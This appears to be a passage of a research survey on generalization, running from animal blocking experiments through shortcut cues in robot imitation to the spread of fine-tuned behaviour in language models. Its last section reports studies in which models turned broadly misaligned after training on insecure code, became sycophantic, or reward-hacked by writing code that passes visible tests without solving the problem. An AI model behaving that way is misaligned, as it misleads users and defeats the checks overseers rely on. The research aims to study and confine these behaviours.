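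The usual test of whether a dimension's weight transfers is to change the task and all the stimuli. In an experiment published in 1969, 16 pigeons chose between keys that showed lines of different colours and orientations, and only one of the two dimensions predicted food. The birds then learned a second problem with new colours and orientations. They learned it faster if the same dimension still predicted food than if the other one did. Because the stimuli were new, learned responses to particular colours or orientations cannot easily explain the advantage.

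The birds may have transferred a habit of looking in the right place. In later experiments, pigeons paid more attention to visual patterns that had helped solve a problem, but not to plain colours that had helped. This change seemed to come from how the birds positioned themselves to look, rather than from later processing in the brain. A robot with a fixed camera cannot acquire such a habit, although one that moves its own camera might.

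A dimension can also lose weight when it stops varying. In *Attention Shifts in a Maintained Discrimination* (1969), pigeons received food for pecking only when a light of one wavelength came with a sound of one frequency. Then either the light or the sound stayed at its rewarded value while the other kept changing. In later tests, the constant cue had lost much of its control over pecking. If a policy behaved similarly, further training at a single table height could make it less sensitive to height.

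### Overshadowing and blocking

When two cues both predict the right action, an animal may learn mainly about one of them. In an experiment published in 1961, Reynolds rewarded two pigeons for pecking at a white triangle on a red background, but not at a white circle on a green one. He then showed the shapes and colours separately. One bird pecked mainly at the triangle and the other mainly at the red key, though both had solved the original problem. Two robots could likewise reproduce the demonstrations with the red mug and the blue bowl while relying on different features.

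In overshadowing, a cue gains less control over behavior because another cue is present during training. The lit key was such a cue for some of the pigeons that learned to peck with a tone on.

Blocking depends on what the animal has learned before. Kamin demonstrated it in the 1960s with rats that pressed a bar for food. He paired a noise, a light or both with a shock. To measure how much the signal suppressed pressing, he divided the number of presses during the signal by the total for the signal and an equal period just before it. A ratio of 0.5 means the signal had no effect, and 0 means the rat stopped pressing.

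| Training before the test with the light alone | Suppression ratio |
|---|---|
| 8 trials with noise and light together | 0.05 |
| 16 trials with noise alone, then 8 with both | 0.45 |
| 24 trials with noise alone | 0.44 |
| 8 trials with both, then 16 with noise alone | 0.25 |

Rats that already feared the noise learned almost nothing about the light, though they had as many light-shock pairings as the rats in the top row. Theodor (1965) notes in a thesis that the result depends on whether training with the single cue comes before or after training with both.

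In 1972 Rescorla and Wagner proposed a rule that covers both effects:

ΔVᵢ = αᵢ(λ − ΣV)

Vᵢ is how strongly cue i predicts the outcome, αᵢ is how quickly the animal learns about that cue, λ is the strength the outcome can support, and ΣV is the summed prediction of all the cues present. Blough's account of peak shift applies the same rule to many small elements of a stimulus.

Suppose λ is 1, and α is 0.3 for the noise and 0.1 for the light. If both cues start with zero associative strength and always occur together, the noise ends at 0.75 and the light at 0.25. This is called overshadowing, because either cue trained alone would have reached 1. Blocking occurs if the noise has already reached 1 before the light is added, since the error λ − ΣV is then zero and the light gains no strength.

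This rule is compatible with Shepard's curve. In *Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning*, a network that learns by a version of the rule produces an approximately exponential gradient if it has units for single features and for pairs of features. As two stimuli differ in more features, the number of units they share falls steeply at first and then more slowly. With three features, identical stimuli share six units, three for single features and three for pairs. Stimuli that differ in one feature share three units, those that differ in two share one, and those that differ in all three share none.

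Rescorla and Wagner's rule leaves out one apparent effect of blocking. In 1971 Mackintosh and Turner reported that animals were slow to learn about a blocked cue later, even when they needed it. The animals seem to have learned to ignore the cue, so its learning rate α must have fallen.

### Maze agents with more than one goal

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found similar effects in artificial agents. The agents saw a small maze as an image and had to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat the rewarded ones. They gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step.

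The 12 possible goals combined three colours with four shapes. Agents trained on one goal for 3 million steps, and some then trained on a second goal for another 3 million. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward. Brown and Young trained 298 agents and tested each one on 276 pairs of objects, including some with colours or shapes that had never appeared in a goal. They ran 100 episodes with each pair.

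Training did not determine which object an agent should prefer in these pairs, but the agents' preferences were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores predicted how often the agent would choose one object over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's choices predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties.

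To predict agents' preferences from their training history, Brown and Young built a model with 57 parameters shared by all the agents. It identified the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, or 79.0% when they left out the possibility of reaching neither object. Both figures are for the data they used to fit the model, but it predicted agents with other training histories almost as well. Its average error on those agents, measured by how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, was 0.153. The error was 0.368 when all outcomes were treated as equally likely, and 0.207 for a version of the model that considered only the last goal.

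The agents' preferences followed three patterns:

- Shape usually counted for more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black.
- Early goals persisted. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still sought blue objects and diamonds.
- A shared feature suppressed a new one. After training on a red diamond, an agent that then trained on a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

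### Training as repeated projection

Brown and Young's model describes an object by a list φ of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. An entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 otherwise. Training changes a second list, w, also with ten numbers. A fixed table S converts w into feature values, and the value of an object is the sum of the values of its features:

v = φ·Sw

If only one object is present, the agent reaches it with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). With two objects, a and b, it reaches a with probability e^(vₐ)/(1 + e^(vₐ) + e^(v_b)). The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither. A feature therefore multiplies the odds of choosing an object by a fixed factor, much as a matching feature does in Nosofsky's model with one stored example of each category.

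The model assumes that training increases this quantity:

J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second rewards some randomness, in an amount set by τ. To find how J changes with w, multiply three derivatives:

- dJ/dp = 1 + τ ln((1 − p)/p) = 1 − τv
- dp/dv = p(1 − p)
- the gradient of v with respect to w, which is Sᵀφ.

The result is:

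∇J = (1 − τv)p(1 − p)Sᵀφ

Training on one goal therefore always moves w along the same line, in the direction Sᵀφ, and stops when v reaches 1/τ. Brown and Young's fitted τ of 0.698 gives a final value of 1.43, at which the agent would reach a lone goal 81% of the time. If training runs until it stops, the new list is:

w′ = w + (1/τ − v)Sᵀφ/‖Sᵀφ‖²

The lists that give this goal a value of 1/τ form a hyperplane, a flat surface in the ten-dimensional space of possible lists. The formula projects w onto this hyperplane, which means it moves w to the nearest point on it. Training on a second goal then projects the updated w onto that goal's own hyperplane. Early preferences persist because each projection makes the smallest change to w that gives the current goal its full value.

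Training on φ also changes the value of any other object φ′, by:

(1/τ − v) × φ′ᵀSSᵀφ/φᵀSSᵀφ

This is the error on the goal multiplied by a measure of similarity, as in the formula for how one training step spreads through a network. The matrix SSᵀ acts as the kernel. Its diagonal entries measure how strongly each feature drives generalization: 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for rings and plus signs, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. Diamonds count for less than red or blue, although shapes outweigh colours on average. The other entries measure how training on one feature affects another. The entry for diamonds and filled circles is positive, at 1.3, so training on diamonds also makes circles more attractive, perhaps because the two look alike at 16 pixels across.

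The next table uses Brown and Young's fitted matrix in the projection formula, with w starting at zero and each stage of training run to convergence. Values are fractions of 1/τ, so those for the two features of the last goal always add up to 1.

| Goals, in order | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.56 | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Red cross | 0.33 | −0.05 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
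| Blue diamond, red cross | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Red diamond, red cross | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Red cross, red diamond | 0.72 | −0.07 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

The calculation reproduces overshadowing, because red gains 0.56 when it occurs with a diamond but only 0.33 when it occurs with the more salient cross. Starting with a blue diamond hardly affects what the agent later learns about crosses, but starting with a red diamond cuts the value of crosses from 0.67 to 0.25. Showing the red cross before the red diamond raises the value of crosses to 0.58.

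Brown and Young saw such order effects in the real agents when the goals shared a feature. But averaged over all the agents, order mattered little. A version of the model that ignored order had an error of 0.155, compared with 0.153 for the full model.

### Is the suppression blocking?

The calculation closely resembles Kamin's experiment. After training on a red diamond, a red cross already has 42% of its full value, so less error remains to drive learning about crosses. Blocking is only partial because some of the value went to the diamond shape in the first stage. If the agent had learned to give red alone the full value, it would have had almost nothing left to learn from a red cross. Some of the agents' training records also fit this explanation. Rewards often dropped when the goal changed, but not in some cases where the new goal had a feature the agent already sought.

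Brown and Young also mention loss of plasticity, the tendency of networks to learn less readily after long training. That cannot be the whole explanation, because agents whose first goal shared no feature with the second had trained for just as long but valued the new features much more.

They also link the suppression to gradient starvation, which Pezeshki and colleagues analysed in 2021. A feature that is easy to learn soon reduces the error on the training examples, which leaves little gradient for learning other useful features. Behaviour cloning should be prone to this. With the usual cloning loss, the gradient that raises the log-odds of the demonstrated action has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the policy gives that action. Once an easy feature has raised p from 0.5 to 0.99, this gradient is only a fiftieth as large. This could be one reason why some robot policies match situations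 by camera view or background.

The maze experiments do not show whether blocking also makes a network ignore a cue later, as Mackintosh and Turner found in animals. Brown and Young's model keeps S fixed, so it cannot represent a change in how quickly the agent learns about a feature. Testing for such a change would require a third stage, in which agents with and without earlier blocking train on a blue cross. If blocking had only left crosses with a low value, the model should predict both groups' preferences with the same S. If crosses gained less value in the blocked group than the model predicts, those agents would have learned to ignore them.

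It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond these mazes. All the agents used the same learning algorithm and a convolutional network, which applies small filters across an image. Earlier studies found that such networks tend to classify by shape rather than colour, so another architecture might weight the features differently. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, although the many combinations of goals partly make up for this. They also assumed that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which is reasonable for coloured shapes but may not be for the objects in a kitchen.

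The agents learned from reward rather than from demonstrations, which could matter. An agent that already seeks red objects reaches a red cross and collects its reward, so further training changes it little. Cloning also penalizes any departure from the demonstrator's route, even if the policy would have reached the goal. To test blocking in imitation, an engineer could clone a policy from successful routes to a red diamond and then to a red cross, and offer it a choice between a red ring and a blue cross. The comparison policy would start with routes to a black diamond instead.

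If blocking occurs in cloned policies, more examples that the policy already gets right will not help much. A kitchen robot that has learned to grasp red things by the handle and blue things by the rim would learn almost nothing from seeing another red mug grasped by the handle, but a lot from seeing a blue mug grasped that way.

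## When imitators match situations on accidental cues

A shortcut cue is a feature that predicts the demonstrator's action in the training data but is not the reason for it. Colour is a shortcut cue for a robot that has learned to grasp red things by the handle and blue things by the rim. Such cues are hard to avoid in imitation because the recordings show what the demonstrator did but not why, so an agent can lower its cloning loss by using any feature that predicts the action, even one that doesn't matter to the task. Once the agent starts acting, its actions also change what it sees next, and a cue that was reliable in the recordings may stop being reliable.

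A feature can mislead a policy even if it never varied in training. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, a robot's handling of a cube came to depend on the surroundings. It had trained with six irrelevant cubes whose colours and positions never changed, so relying on them could not cause errors on the demonstrations.

### More information and worse driving

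*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees the same view with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes. Both networks reach a low loss, but the one that sees the dashboard drives badly because it has learned to brake when the brake light is on. When that network drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so nothing prompts it to start braking.

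To test whether this happens, de Haan and colleagues gave networks the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input in five simulated tasks. In Pong, the action appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. The network given this number predicted held-out demonstrations better than the one without it, but scored lower when it played. Across the tasks, networks with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to match those without it or failed completely.

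The same pattern appeared in an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in a realistic video game, some given a record of the car's recent path and some not. The policy with the record predicted held-out driving better, but it drove 54% as far as the policy without it and needed more than twice as many interventions. In both cases, an engineer who chose between the policies by their loss on held-out demonstrations would have picked the worse one.

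### The copycat problem

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) traced many of these failures to a policy that repeats the demonstrator's previous action. They expect this copycat problem wherever the demonstrator's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can work out the last action from recent observations. Two camera frames may be enough, because they show whether the car is moving.

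Suppose a recording has 100 steps, in which a driver waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. The driver's action changes only once. A policy can then go wrong as follows:

1. In training, the policy learns to give a probability of 0.99 to repeating the previous action. This is right at 99 of the 100 steps, so the average loss is 0.056. A policy that watched the light and gave the right action a probability of 0.9 every time would have a higher loss, 0.105.
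2. Using both cues would lower the loss further, but the previous action largely blocks learning about the light. Only the step at which the driver pulls away still pushes the policy strongly towards using the light.
3. On held-out recordings the policy does just as well, because the previous action there is still the driver's.
4. On the road, the previous action is the policy's own. It brakes because it was braking, and when the light turns green it still gives braking a probability of 0.99. If it always takes the most probable action, it never moves.

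This policy's similarity measure weights the previous action heavily and the light almost not at all, so waiting at a green light counts as nearly the same situation as waiting at a red one.

Wen and colleagues trained a small network to detect copying by predicting an agent's next action from its previous nine. Imitators were more predictable than their experts in all six simulated robot bodies. The prediction error was 8 times lower for the imitator than for the expert in a hopping robot, and 38 times lower in a humanoid. The imitators whose actions were most predictable also tended to earn the least reward, and some that controlled a simulated cheetah never started to run.

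The problem persists in recent planning software for self-driving cars. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, argue that good scores on recorded traffic may only show that a planner can extend the car's current motion. Their benchmark keeps one second of recorded history fixed and assigns the car different destinations. Some require a turn or a lane change, so a planner that extends the history the same way every time cannot reach them all.

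### Fragmented robot datasets

Much larger datasets have not removed the problem. Open X-Embodiment pools over a million recorded robot runs from collections that different laboratories made separately. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three policies trained on this dataset to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the collections. In simulation, all three consistently went instead to pick up a Coke can, a task from another collection.

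Xing and colleagues identify two causes: each collection has little variety, and the gaps between collections are large. The background or camera view then reveals which collection a picture resembles, and so which task is likely. They measure the link between a relevant factor u, such as the object, and an irrelevant one v, such as the camera view, by:

Ī = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

H is entropy, a measure of variety in bits, and I is mutual information, the number of bits that one factor reveals about the other. Ī is 0 if the factors are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. Suppose two collections of equal size share no objects or views, and that object and view are unrelated within each. Then:

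Ī = 4/(C + 4)

C is the sum of the entropies of objects and views within the two collections. With one object and one view in each, C is 0 and Ī is 1. With four equally common objects and four equally common views in each, C is 8 and Ī falls to 0.33. In both cases, the view still reveals the collection, which provides one bit of information. Variety within the collections reduces that bit's share of the total, but only overlap between them can remove it. Xing and colleagues also prove an upper limit on Ī that falls to zero when the collections share all their objects and views.

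They tested this in simulation by training policies with each of two ranges of camera views paired with its own set of object positions, then testing them with the pairs swapped. When they widened the ranges or brought them closer together, all three kinds of policy went from no successes on swapped pairs to some. More variety could also do harm. One model's success on swapped pairs dropped to zero when they raised the number of views from two to ten by giving each task its own view.

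They also fine-tuned π0, a vision-language-action model, on a real robot with two objects, each filmed from its own camera position. When they swapped the views, the robot followed the instruction 20% of the time. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both cameras raised this to 75%, and the robot stopped doing the task it had learned to associate with the camera view.

If the third object supplied half the demonstrations from each camera, Ī would still be 0.4, so the correlation did not have to vanish for the new demonstrations to work. They probably worked because each view now appeared with two instructions, so a policy had to use the instruction to fit the demonstrations.

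### Robots that follow the scene or the wrong part of the instruction

Several experiments from the autumn of 2026 show that a scene can override an instruction. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports 21,350 runs of the model OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. In one group of tasks, the layout of the scene predicts the task. When the instruction named a different task in the same scene, the model did the scene's usual task in 97% to 100% of runs and the instructed one in at most 1%. Replacing the instruction with gibberish made no difference. In another group, where only the instruction distinguishes the tasks, the model followed it 97% of the time. The model could therefore use language, but it did so only where training had offered no easier cue.

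Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found that changing the instruction given to such a model changes the action predictions read from its intermediate layers, but that the instruction contributes only weakly to the final action.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found two shortcuts in six vision-language-action models. When they swapped the requested object with another, five of the models almost always reached for the place where the requested object had stood in training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the object itself in 42 of 200 runs. When they kept the scene the same but asked for a different object, three models went to the place that belonged to the scene's original task. The other three, all from the π0 family, mostly went to where the newly named object had stood in training. The first three models match situations by scene,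 while the π0 models match them by the words of the instruction but still give too little weight to where the object is now.

In π0.5, the instruction can affect the action by two routes. It can act directly, or through the part of the network that represents the image, where the object's name helps to pick out a region. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn, using a stricter count that excluded ambiguous cases:

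| Condition | Runs that reached the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 29 |
| Image route blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

The model was therefore already using the object's position, but the direct route pulled the arm back to the old place. Without the direct route, the model still reached objects in their original places in 199 of 200 runs. Both routes lead to the same spot when the objects haven't moved, so success in familiar scenes cannot show which route controls the arm.

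### Causal confusion or feedback

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) disputes that causal confusion explains the driving failures. It attributes the failures to covariate shift, a difference between the situations in training and those the agent meets later, which feedback from the agent's own actions makes worse. It argues that the learner in de Haan and colleagues' experiments observes every variable that matters, so no hidden common cause can confuse it, and that plain cloning would recover the demonstrator's policy given unlimited data covering every situation.

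They distinguish three levels of difficulty. In the easiest, which the guarantee from Foster and colleagues covers, the candidate policies include the demonstrator's own. In the hardest, they don't, and the demonstrator never visits some of the states the learner reaches, so errors can grow with the square of the task's length. A policy that errs once in 1,000 steps on the demonstrator's states could then make up to 10 errors in a 100-step run, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound. In between are tasks where the demonstrator occasionally visits every state. For these, training can use a simulator to find the states the learner reaches too often and give them more weight, without further help from the demonstrator.

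Spencer and colleagues also found that plain cloning came close to the demonstrator on most of seven standard control tasks. They repeated some earlier experiments in which cloning had done badly, including those of de Haan and colleagues, and got reasonable results with better optimization and different networks. That weakens the original evidence, because some of the failures came from how the networks were trained.

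But feedback cannot explain every case. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the agent chooses a route once and something missing from the recordings distorts what it learns. Because the agent makes only one decision, errors cannot compound, and methods designed for covariate shift provably change nothing.

To separate the two explanations when every cue is visible, an experimenter can break the link between cue and task and examine the agent's response to the first observation, before it has acted. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, did this with two tasks that each had their own camera view in training. They paired each view with the other task's instruction and calculated what they call the action margin:

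m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

Here h is the embedding from which the model computes its action, c_task is the average embedding for the instructed task in the original pairings, and c_cue is the average embedding for the task originally paired with the view. A positive m means that the model embeds the new situation closer to training cases with the same view than to those with the same instruction.

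Across 21 combinations of model and camera angle, the action margin at the first observation closely tracked how often the robot later did the wrong task (a rank correlation of 0.83). Feedback cannot have caused a wrong match at that point, because the robot had not yet acted. The swapped pairings are still a shift from the training data, so the broad diagnosis of Spencer and colleagues holds, but the agent's actions did not produce that shift. In the driving example, the equivalent test would be to edit a recorded picture of an empty road so that the brake light is on. If the policy brakes, it relies on the light. If it handles such pictures correctly and fails only after driving for a while, feedback is the better explanation.

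The experiment also shows that the shortcut depends on the model as well as the data. When the views were furthest apart, π0 followed the view in 99% of swapped runs. A smaller model, SmolVLA, never did, although it completed the instructed task only 10% of the time. SmolVLA did follow the scene in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, so a model that does not follow one cue may still follow another.

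### What the remedies do to the similarity measure

When the irrelevant factor varies in the training data, the imitator no longer benefits from relying on it. The third object did this for the camera view. Xing and colleagues also used an image generator to show each recording from the other camera's position, which was less effective but needed no new demonstrations. Both methods require an engineer to know which factor to vary and to avoid tying its new values to particular tasks.

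Removing an input, as covering the dashboard does, sets its weight to zero. This is risky if the input also carries something useful, such as the car's speed. De Haan and colleagues therefore trained one network on random subsets of its inputs. Each subset defined a candidate policy that gave full weight to the inputs it included and none to the rest. They then ran candidates to see which subset earned the most reward. For a simulated hopping robot, a few tens of runs identified the right inputs. The method works less well if each input mixes several factors, as the pixels of an image do, unless another network first separates the factors.

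Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, kept a trained robot policy fixed and added a small network to correct its actions. The network's training target was a human operator's action minus the policy's action. If the network also receives the policy's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly, and it then has to learn the operator's whole behaviour from a few examples. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the original policy succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding a correction network that received the policy's action lowered success to 40%, while adding one that received only the size of that action raised it to 95%.

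Other methods change the embedding. Wen and colleagues train a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's embedding, and train the policy to make that prediction fail. The second network also receives the correct next action, so training does not push the policy to discard information that the two actions share. Gerigk and colleagues use similar adversarial training to stop the policy from inferring the task from the image. Simple classifiers could still identify the task from the image representation afterwards, but this cue had been too unstable during training for the policy to rely on, while the instruction stayed the same.

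Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, specify directly what should count as similar. They train an encoder to give similar embeddings to the same recorded movement under different camera views, backgrounds and lighting, and then train the policy to predict that encoder's embedding of what comes next. In the finished policy's embedding, the same movement in two different settings had an average cosine similarity of 0.94, compared with 0.55 for different movements in the same setting. (Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction.)

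Varied images alone did not achieve this. When Kim and colleagues gave the same altered images to an ordinary cloned policy, it succeeded 38% of the time under new visual conditions, compared with 69% for their method. They warn that too much invariance can also hurt, because a background irrelevant to one task may matter to another.

Zhang and colleagues adjust the balance between the trained network's two routes while it runs, without retraining it. At each step they remove the direct route's effect and add five times the image route's effect. This adjustment cannot help if the network fails to locate an object by name, as happened with a bottle of barbecue sauce. An earlier method strengthens the whole instruction, which amplifies both routes, and it lowered success on the original tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%.

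The table gives results for cases where the cue misleads. The rows show what each remedy gained, but they don't show which remedy is best because the tasks differ.

| Remedy | Success before and after | Rate or score for following the cue | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third object, real robot (Xing and colleagues) | 20% → 75% | 0.60 → 0 | New demonstrations |
| Generated camera views, real robot (Xing and colleagues) | 20% → 55% | 0.60 → 0.15 | Generating a new image for every frame |
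| Unstable image cue, π0 (Gerigk and colleagues) | 0% → 48% | 0.99 → 0 | Task labels, and tuning for each model |
| Unstable image cue, π0.5 (Gerigk and colleagues) | 0% → 28% | 1.00 → 0.28 | Success on familiar pairings falls from 66% to 45% |
| Invariant embedding, real robot (Kim and colleagues) | 30% → 80% | 0.47 → 0 | Pretraining on about 158,000 recorded runs |
| Rebalanced routes, π0.5 (Zhang and colleagues) | 17% → 41% | Not given | More computation, and success on original tasks falls from 96.7% to 95.2% |

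The average for π0.5 in the fourth row combines two training runs that lost the shortcut with a third that still followed the view about 90% of the time.

Engineers can ask the demonstrator what to do in states that the policy itself has reached, which doesn't require anyone to identify the cue. In DAgger, the best-known method of this kind, an expert labels those states and the engineer retrains the policy on them. For the copycat car, this would add an example of a stationary car at a green light, labelled "drive", where repeating the previous action would keep the car stopped. The method also deals with feedback, because the training data come to include the results of the agent's own mistakes.

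Corrections take up the expert's time. DAgger needed hundreds of expert queries on one simple control task and tens of thousands on the hopping robot to match the results that de Haan and colleagues got with a small number. Corrections can improve performance more if a small network learns from them while the main policy stays fixed. Guo and colleagues used this approach to raise a real robot's success at inserting plugs from 10% to 53% with two hours of human takeovers. Retraining the whole policy with the same amount of human effort reached 20%. Each figure comes from only 30 attempts.

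Even so, the demonstrator can correct only what the agent does in the states it visits. If a robot always does one task under one camera and another task under a second camera, it can pick the right task from the camera view while ignoring the instruction, and any number of corrections could leave that shortcut in place.

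## How far fine-tuned behaviour spreads in language models

A robot that chooses its task from the camera view has learned something narrower than its teacher intended, but fine-tuned language models often make the opposite error and apply a behaviour far beyond the kind of example that taught it. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming requests. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as advice to break the law or the claim that AI should enslave humans.

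The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of such questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

A request for help with copying a file and a complaint about a husband share almost no subject matter, so topic cannot be the most important dimension here. The stated purpose of the request seems to matter more. Training on the same insecure code did not lead to similar misbehaviour when the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class, and neither did training on secure code.

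Misalignment can spread through lists of numbers. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then had it generate number sequences. They removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned.

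The same kind of spread occurs with harmless material. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) describes a result from *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), in which a model trained to give nineteenth-century bird names began to act in general as if it came from that century. The period of the names predicted the model's behaviour better than their subject did.

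That makes sense in hindsight, but such associations are hard to predict. Terry trained one copy of a model to name favourite sports teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states, with just under 100 examples each. He expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both copies changed their answers to nine political questions, but in similar ways and without a clear political direction. They may simply have learned to state opinions, or become less coherent.

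### Training prompts and the default persona

Developers often fine-tune a model under a fixed system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. Some behaviours then appear only under that prompt, while others appear under almost any prompt. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose an explanation based on personas, the characters a model adopts in different contexts. The default persona is the one it adopts without a system prompt, usually a helpful assistant.

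On their account, the default persona influences what the model does under every other prompt. If a training prompt brings out a persona close to the default, training changes this shared part and the behaviour spreads. If the prompt brings out a very different persona, training mostly changes something specific to that persona.

To test this, Zhao and colleagues trained models on four behaviours:

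- mentioning goblins in answers to unrelated questions
- keeping mathematical reasoning short
- sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong solution to a mathematics problem
- reward hacking, here writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem.

They trained each behaviour under 15 system prompts in two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, which made 120 fine-tuned models. They then tested each one under its own training prompt and under others. If B(s′; s) is how strongly a model trained under prompt s shows the behaviour under prompt s′, the narrowness of its generalization is:

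Δ(s) = B(s; s) − average of B(s′; s) over the other prompts s′

A Qwen model trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" did so in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and an average of 39.4% under other prompts, a narrowness of 16.6 percentage points. With three other training prompts, the behaviour hardly spread, appearing in an average of 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and 0.4% under others. The averages for other prompts exclude those that ask for the behaviour.

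Zhao and colleagues measured the distance from each prompt s to the default s₀ before any fine-tuning:

d(s, s₀) = average over the middle layers of 1 − cos(μ(s), μ(s₀))

Here μ(s) is the model's persona vector for prompt s at a given layer. It is the layer's activation at the last input token, averaged over 10,000 inputs that each consist of the prompt followed by a passage of web text. Identical prompts are at distance 0.

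The further a training prompt was from the default, the narrower the behaviour tended to be. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama across the four behaviours. The paper's abstract mistakenly says the reverse, that narrowness rises with similarity to the default. These correlations leave about half or more of the variation unexplained, so Zhao and colleagues use distance to judge which training prompts will confine a behaviour better, not to calculate how far it will spread.

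They also tested which part of the input the learned behaviour depended on. In models trained for goblins or reward hacking, they replaced the activations in one layer with those from the model before fine-tuning. Restoring the activations at the system prompt weakened narrow behaviours most, while restoring them at the tokens that open the assistant's reply had more effect on broad ones. Those opening tokens are the same under every prompt, which helps explain why a change there would carry over to other prompts.

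### Bringing a prompt closer to the default

A correlation could arise because distant prompts differ from the default in some other way that matters. Zhao and colleagues therefore changed the distance directly. They took the prompt "You are an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human" and trained the model to respond to 8,000 web passages under it as it would have responded with no system prompt. Only then did they train the target behaviour under the mentor prompt. In other runs, they matched the mentor's responses to those of another persona, or matched two unrelated personas to each other as a control:

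| Training before the target behaviour | Distance from mentor to default | Narrowness, goblins | Narrowness, sycophancy | Narrowness, reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor matched to default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor matched to an amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Mentor matched to an angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Mentor matched to a competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
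| An echo matched to an amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Matching the mentor to the default made all three behaviours spread more widely, and the same happened with two other training prompts. This is much better evidence than the correlation. But the control run, which hardly changed the distance, also made sycophancy spread more widely (its narrowness fell from 26.0 to 16.9), so some of the effect on sycophancy may come from extra training of any kind.

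Earlier training on one behaviour can similarly make a later one spread further, much as early goals persisted in the maze agents. After training on goblins without a system prompt, the model learned sycophancy under other prompts with an average narrowness of 7.4, compared with 20.7 without the goblin training. A developer who fine-tunes a model in several stages could therefore see a behaviour spread further than it would if trained alone.

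Zhao and colleagues then tried to stop the spread by holding the default persona in place. Their method, persona-preserving regularization, adds a penalty to the training loss:

L = L_task + average over x of KL(f₀(· | s₀, x) ‖ f(· | s₀, x))

L_task is the ordinary loss under the training prompt, f₀ is the model before fine-tuning, f is the model during fine-tuning, and x is a user's message. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the penalty grows as the model's responses without a system prompt differ more from those of f₀.

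In the Qwen model trained to mention goblins under a "helpful assistant" prompt, the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly to 61.0%. The penalty also confined reward hacking, cutting its rate under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7%. Although the penalty applied only to responses without a system prompt, it changed behaviour under many prompts that never appeared in training.

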